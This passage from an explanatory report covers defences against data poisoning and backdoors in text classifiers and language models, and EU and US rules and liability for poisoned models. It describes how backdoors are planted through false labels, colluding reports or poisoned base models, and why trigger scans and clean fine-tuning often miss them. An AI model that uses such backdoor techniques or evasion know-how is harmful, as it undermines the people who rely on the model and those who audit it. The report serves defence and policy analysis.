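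All 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT, so a backdoor in BERT itself could have affected every vote. Gupta and Krishna acknowledge that they didn't test attacks on pretrained weights. Dividing the pretraining data would hardly be practical, because a developer would have to train dozens of large language models, each on a small share of the text.

Some of the attacks described earlier also far exceed this guarantee. The 400 colluding email accounts filed 2,000 false reports, far more than 15. An operator could instead group the examples by who supplied them. If each of 50 contractors labels the data for a different model, a dishonest contractor controls only one vote, however many labels they falsify. Overturning a vote of 40 to 10 would then take at least 15 dishonest contractors. This guarantee rests on the same reasoning as the original, but none of the experiments above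 tested it, and it would fail if one person could register as several contractors.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

An organisation that downloads a model can't clean the training data, so it has to work with the model itself. In a 2026 survey, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues describe three defences. Defenders can test the model for a backdoor, check incoming texts for triggers, or retrain the model to remove the unwanted behaviour. All three require access to the model's weights and a small set of clean examples. A customer who can only send texts to a vendor's service doesn't have the weights and depends on the vendor to apply these defences.

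A common way to scan for a trigger is to have a program search for a short string that makes the model give the same label to many unrelated texts. If one string works unusually well, the model may contain a backdoor. The search is hard with text because the number of possible phrases is enormous, and if the trigger is a theme or a style, there may be no single phrase to find.

Pretrained models are even harder to scan, because the attacker may have built the backdoor without knowing what labels a buyer would use, so there is no particular wrong label to search for. *LMSanitator* (2024) reports that the best existing detectors failed on such backdoors because their searches rarely settled on a trigger, and it proposes a different method for finding and removing them.

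The 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier show that removing a backdoor depends heavily on knowing what it is. Souly and colleagues greatly weakened a language-switching backdoor by training directly against it, but the file-path backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived three stages of clean training that did not target it. Buyers therefore cannot rely on ordinary fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

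These were tests of how well backdoors survive, so they don't show how often a scanner would miss one. Li, Zhao and colleagues also give no failure rates in their overview of these defences. The answer matters in both directions, because a scanner that is usually right can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one model in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of those but also flags 2% of clean models. The chance that a flagged model really contains a backdoor is then:

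0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4%

A vendor that says its model passed a scan should be able to state the scan's false-positive and false-negative rates and the types of trigger it covered. Researchers can measure these error rates on models with known backdoors, such as the deliberately poisoned ones that Godey and colleagues released.

### Limiting the damage during use

Operators can also limit the harm from poison that gets through. A filter that learns from user reports is safer if the operator quarantines new reports for a week or two before training on them. This gives honest users time to contradict false reports and the operator time to notice accounts that act together. Quarantine works best when the operator also gives less weight to reports from new accounts. However, it means the filter learns about new scams a week or two late.

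Before a retrained filter goes live, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same recent emails and look at which labels changed. If the labels on 40 emails about parking fines have all changed from "phishing" to "legitimate", a reviewer could notice the pattern even though overall accuracy is the same. The comparison will miss a trigger that no recent email contains.

A second model helps if the attacker has not poisoned it too. Suppose a backdoor gets 90% of an attacker's phishing emails past the main filter, and a separately trained model lets through only 1% of them. If the operator delivers an email only when both models approve it, and their errors are unrelated, the share that arrives is:

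0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.9%

Four or five of 500 phishing emails would arrive, instead of 450. In practice, more would arrive if some emails were convincing enough to fool both models. The benefit could disappear if both models started from the same poisoned base model or learned from the same false reports.

This rule also makes the opposite attack easier, because an attacker who wants to block a rival's emails would need to poison only one of the two models. An operator who worries about both errors could have people review every disagreement between the models, if there are few enough.

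Human review is most useful for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as stopping a benefit or rejecting a job applicant. Reviewers should form their own view of the text before they see the model's label, because otherwise they may simply approve it. They also need to check some of the items that the model dismissed, or they will never see the alerts and applications that a poisoned model hides. Reviewers who don't know that an attack is possible may correct individual errors without realising that the errors share a cause, so somebody has to compare the corrections.

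To recover from poisoning, an operator needs to have kept earlier versions of the model, the data used to train each one, and a record of who supplied each example and when. The operator can then restore an earlier version the same day, remove everything from the suspect source, and retrain. Without a record of who supplied the data, the operator may have to discard all recent data. Restoring an earlier version doesn't help if the first version was already poisoned, and it doesn't undo harm already done, such as a stolen password or a lost job.

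### Matching defences to attackers

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence and reasoning above, and assume the operator applies each defence properly. "Web publisher" includes people who comment on others' pages or edit Wikipedia, and "vendor" means a dishonest seller or publisher of data or models.

| Defence | Web publisher | Colluding users | Vendor | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
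| Hashes | Strong against swapped files, otherwise none | None | None | Some, if somebody else keeps the hashes |
| Delayed snapshots | Some, where moderators notice the edit | None | None | None |
| Separate treatment of comments | Some against commenters, none against site owners | None | None | None |
| Machine rewriting | Strong against odd strings, weak against claims | Weak; false labels remain | Some for datasets, none for models | Weak; the insider can add text afterwards |
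| Removing suspicious examples | Some | Some | Some for datasets, none for models | Weak; the insider can undo it |
| Partitioned training | Little; impractical for pretraining | Strong against a few false reports, weak against thousands | Little against a poisoned base model | Weak; the insider can change the groups |
| Trigger scanning and removal | Some | Some | Some, if the buyer has the weights | Some, if an outsider does it |
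| Quarantined labels | None | Strong, unless the accounts look genuine | Little | Little |
| Independent second model | Some | Strong if it learns from other data | Strong if it comes from another source | Some, if other staff control it |
| Human review | Some | Some | Some | Some, if the insider isn't the reviewer |
| Rollback | Little; the poison is in the base model | Strong after discovery | Some, if an older clean model exists | Strong, if the insider can't alter the records |

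Insiders are the hardest attackers to stop with technical methods because they may be able to switch off the defence. Dividing responsibility among several people, as described earlier, therefore matters more than any particular filter. The companies that build base models control most of the defences against web publishers, and organisations that buy a classifier can do little about the base-model stage except choose their supplier carefully.

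### The minimum for a small organisation

A small organisation that buys a classifier probably can't train 50 models or search for triggers in the weights. It can still do the following at modest cost:

- Ask the vendor which base model it used, who supplied and labelled the training data, and whether the classifier learns from other customers' reports. The contract should require the vendor to announce each update and disclose any poisoning it discovers, whatever the law demands.
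- If the classifier comes as a file, download it from the official source, check its hash, and keep the previous version when installing a new one.
- Write about 20 texts with obvious labels, and run each with the names of 200 customers, suppliers, products or places that matter to the organisation. That makes 4,000 quick tests, which the organisation should repeat after every update. If the label changes for only one name, the vendor has something to explain. The test can't find a trigger that isn't on the list.
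- Decide which labels can lead to an action without a person's approval. A filter can move an email to a spam folder by itself, for example, but shouldn't be able to cancel a payment.
- Keep the texts and their labels for as long as privacy rules allow, and have somebody read a random sample each month, including texts that the classifier dismissed.
- Plan how to work without the classifier for a few days. Staff who have no alternative may keep using a model that they already suspect.

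## What do laws and standards require?

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires the makers of certain AI systems to guard against data poisoning, but those duties don't apply yet and will cover only some of the classifiers discussed so far. US guidance on training data is more detailed but mostly voluntary. The laws that could punish a poisoner or compensate a victim mostly deal with break-ins, fraud and defective goods, and how they apply to poisoned text is often unclear.

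### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems and fall mainly on providers, the companies that develop a system and sell or use it under their own name. Deployers, the organisations that only use a system, have lighter duties, such as having people oversee it.

Article 10 requires providers to record where their data came from and how they labelled it, and to use datasets that are relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A dishonest annotator's false labels are errors, so a provider would have to look for them. Clean-label poison fits the rule less well, because every example can be correct while the dataset as a whole trains a backdoor into the model.

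Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs, according to the European Commission's online copy of the text, *Article 15*. Providers must also take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pretrained components. A hacker is plainly an unauthorised third party, but an employee or a paid annotator arguably isn't. The sentence about poisoning isn't limited to third parties, so it probably covers insiders too.

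The EU AI Act doesn't specify how much protection is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the equivalent rule for the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 15 also requires providers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions, but a buyer learns little about poisoning from that figure because a backdoor can leave accuracy unchanged.

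### Which classifiers count as high-risk?

A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, or if it is a regulated product that needs an independent assessment or a safety component of such a product. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples from Annex III. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying systems, so some of the answers below could change.

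| Use of the classifier | Probably high-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job applications | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding on public benefits or visas | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Sorting a clinic's messages by urgency | Only if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Filtering spam and phishing | No | None |
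| Moderating posts | No, though other EU rules cover large platforms | None |
| Trading on news | No | None |
| Sorting computer-security alerts | Probably not, even at a power company | None |
| Ranking documents for a law firm | Probably not; the list covers courts | None |
| Sorting intelligence reports | Outside the Act if used only for national security | None |

The Act lists AI used in critical infrastructure as high-risk only when it is a safety component, and its introduction says that software used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as one. A model that screens security alerts, like the one that dismissed every malicious alert from Alice, could therefore protect an electricity grid without being high-risk.

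The duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products and their safety components a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules also largely exempt systems already on the market. If a vendor sells the first copy of a job-screening product in November 2027, it can keep selling that product under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Retraining the same model on new data may not count as such a change, even though new data can introduce poisoned examples. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

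### What do suppliers have to disclose?

Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had separate duties since August 2025, but have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. They must publish a summary of their training content. In the Commission's template, this includes the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, normally the top 10% by amount of content. Developers must also tell companies that build on the model what types of data it was trained on, where the data came from and how it was selected. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this second duty unless the model is among the most powerful, but must still publish the summary.

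A buyer could learn from such a summary that a model's developer relied heavily on forums where anyone can post. The summary wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned comments on those forums, because it lists sources and not their contents. It could also help an attacker choose where to post.

Makers of high-risk systems need more detail than this. They must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, component or service for the system, specifying the information and technical access the supplier will provide. The 2026 amendments introduced fines for not having one. However, someone who publishes a free component under an open-source licence doesn't need an agreement unless the component is a general-purpose model. A small encoder such as BERT probably isn't one. A vendor could therefore build a job-screening product on a poisoned encoder from a public hub, and the encoder's publisher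 wouldn't have to give the vendor any information. The vendor would still have to meet Articles 10 and 15 itself.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The most specific official advice on training data is NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025). The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI wrote it with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged" to review it. Its main recommendations on outside data are:

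- **Provenance.** Keep a signed record of every change to the data, in a form that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision, and this includes the data used for fine-tuning and human feedback.
- **Hashes.** Publishers of datasets should attach a hash to each original file and check regularly that the files haven't changed. Downloaders should discard any file that fails the check.
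- **Third-party data and models.** Buyers should strongly consider demanding a formal certificate that the supplier's data contains nothing known to be compromised.
- **Web-crawled data.** An organisation that can't afford to check such data should avoid it for now.

Signed revisions would be especially useful against poisoning by annotators and employees, because an investigator could find everything that one person had changed. The certificate is weaker, because a supplier can honestly certify that it knows of no poison in its data when the data contains a backdoor that nobody has found. The agencies call filtering web data "a best-effort endeavor" and say that they can't yet prescribe exact methods.

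Two other pieces of the agencies' advice work poorly against errors an attacker has chosen. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are few of them. But Souly and colleagues, in results published later that year, found that unrelated clean data did little to weaken a backdoor. The agencies also say that abrupt, dramatic changes in a model's performance are more likely to indicate an attack, while slow changes are more likely to reflect natural change in the data. That distinction may help detect an availability attack, but the performance of the poisoned phishing filter described earlier fell by less than half a percentage point.

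NIST describes its report on adversarial machine learning as "voluntary guidance". Against targeted poisoning, NIST suggests controlling access to the training data, cleaning and validating it, and keeping proof of its origin and integrity. It calls such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against", so a company could follow all the advice and still end up with a poisoned model.

### Medical devices

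Software that helps diagnose or treat patients is often a medical device, and its maker may need approval before selling it. The EU's current medical-device rules require manufacturers to manage information-security risks but have no specific requirements for training data. Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act will add such requirements in August 2028 for devices that need independent assessment. The EU has also told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product laws already give equal protection, so that manufacturers don't have to meet the same requirement twice.

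In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance that lists data poisoning among the threats to AI devices and recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected and labelled their training data. Such guidance isn't binding, but a company that ignores it may find it harder to get approval. A separate US law requires makers of internet-connected devices to list their software components, but such a list doesn't identify who labelled the data.

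Many hospital systems fall outside these rules. Software that assigns billing codes is usually an administrative tool, not a medical device, and a general chatbot may not be a medical device either, even if a doctor consults it.

### Is it illegal to publish poisoned text?

Publishing something false on one's own website is usually lawful. It can be unlawful if it defames somebody, manipulates share prices or deceives customers, whether or not a model is trained on it. In the United States, the First Amendment protects many false statements.

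Breaking into a company's server to change its training data is a crime almost everywhere. Employees are a less obvious case because they have permission to use the system, but that permission doesn't always protect them. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who deliberately damaged his employer's systems, even though he was allowed to access them. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against an employee who falsified training labels.

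It is unclear whether anti-hacking law covers text that a crawler collects. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly cause the transmission of information and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and its definition of damage includes harm to the integrity of a program. A prosecutor could argue that a backdoor is such harm, but the defence would reply that the developer chose to fetch the page and train on it. Intent would be hard to prove for most misleading pages, but much easier if the person who posted the page had announced a plan to damage AI models.

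*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) argued that it was uncertain whether the US statute covered people who fool a model without breaking into a system. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Kumar, Penney and colleagues thought that courts in some parts of the country might punish poisoning while others would not. They favoured a narrow reading of the law because it would let researchers test models without fear of prosecution. However, a narrow reading would also leave developers with fewer remedies against real attackers.

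In the English case *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to his former employer's server. The court held that a company's general willingness to receive email doesn't extend to messages sent to disrupt its system. By analogy, a provider that invites users to report spam hasn't consented to thousands of false reports meant to corrupt its filter. The analogy is weaker for a poisoned web page, because its owner sends the page only when a crawler requests it.

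Data poisoning can breach a contract even if it involves no hacking. A user who files false reports probably breaks the email provider's terms, and an annotator who falsifies labels breaks an agreement with the labelling platform. But a contract generally binds only its parties. A commenter may have agreed to a blog's rules, and the blog's owner can delete the comment, but an AI developer that later scrapes the page usually has no contract with the commenter.

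Segre's *Envenenar la IA* notes a debate over whether artists who poison their own pictures in self-defence could be liable if a model damaged by those pictures harmed somebody else. An artist could argue that the developer copied the pictures without permission and at its own risk, but this argument is weaker against an injured patient, who had no part in the copying.

### Who pays when a buyer inherits the poison?

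Suppose the clinic in the earlier example, where a patient's urgent message waited all weekend, had bought its classifier from a vendor that relied on the contractor's false labels. The contractor's employee is most to blame but probably can't pay damages and may never be identified.

The patient could sue the clinic for negligence, and her case would be stronger if it had let the model delay messages without any human check. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, she could also claim against the software's manufacturer without proving that it was careless. She would have to show that the software was defective and caused her injury, although a court can presume some of this if the technology makes proof too difficult. The manufacturer couldn't reduce her compensation by blaming the contractor's employee, but it could try to recover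 the money from the contractor. In many countries, it could escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, which might be a serious defence if the backdoor was well hidden.

The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. It wouldn't help an investor who lost money because a model misread the news, or an applicant who lost a job. The investment firm would have to rely on its contract with the data vendor, and such contracts often limit damages to the fees paid. A firm that downloaded a free model would usually have no claim, because open-source licences typically disclaim any warranty. The applicant might have a discrimination claim, but probably not if the trigger was something like the name of a small college, which may have no connection to race, sex or another protected characteristic.

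### Could anyone check compliance?

The table below lists each kind of attacker and who is best placed to stop them. The last column is a judgement about what an inspector could confirm.

| Attacker | Who would have to stop them | Main rule or guidance | What an inspector could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web publisher or commenter | Developer of the base model | EU training summary; US advice on filtering | Which sources the developer names, but not that they are clean |
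| Buyer of a lapsed domain | Publisher and downloader of the dataset | US advice on hashes | Nearly everything, by repeating the hash check |
| Colluding users | Operator of the classifier | Article 15 if high-risk; otherwise mostly the operator's own terms | That limits and account checks exist |
| Paid annotator | Labelling firm and provider | Article 10; contracts | Who labelled what, and whether a sample is correct |
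| Dishonest vendor | Buyer | Written agreements; certificates | That the documents exist |
| Employee or intruder | Employer | Article 15; criminal law | Access rights and logs, unless the attacker controlled them |

An inspector can check whether a company keeps records and limits access, but can't certify that a model has no backdoor. NIST cites research showing that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. For example, if 100 emails containing the same phrase are labeled "legitimate", an inspector can't tell from the count alone whether somebody planted them.

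Many text classifiers will go on sale without an independent inspection. According to the 2026 amendments, biometric systems are currently the only ones listed in Annex III that involve an outside assessor, so the vendor of a job-screening model will assess its own compliance. National authorities can demand the paperwork later, but they would need a reason to suspect that model, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to provide one.
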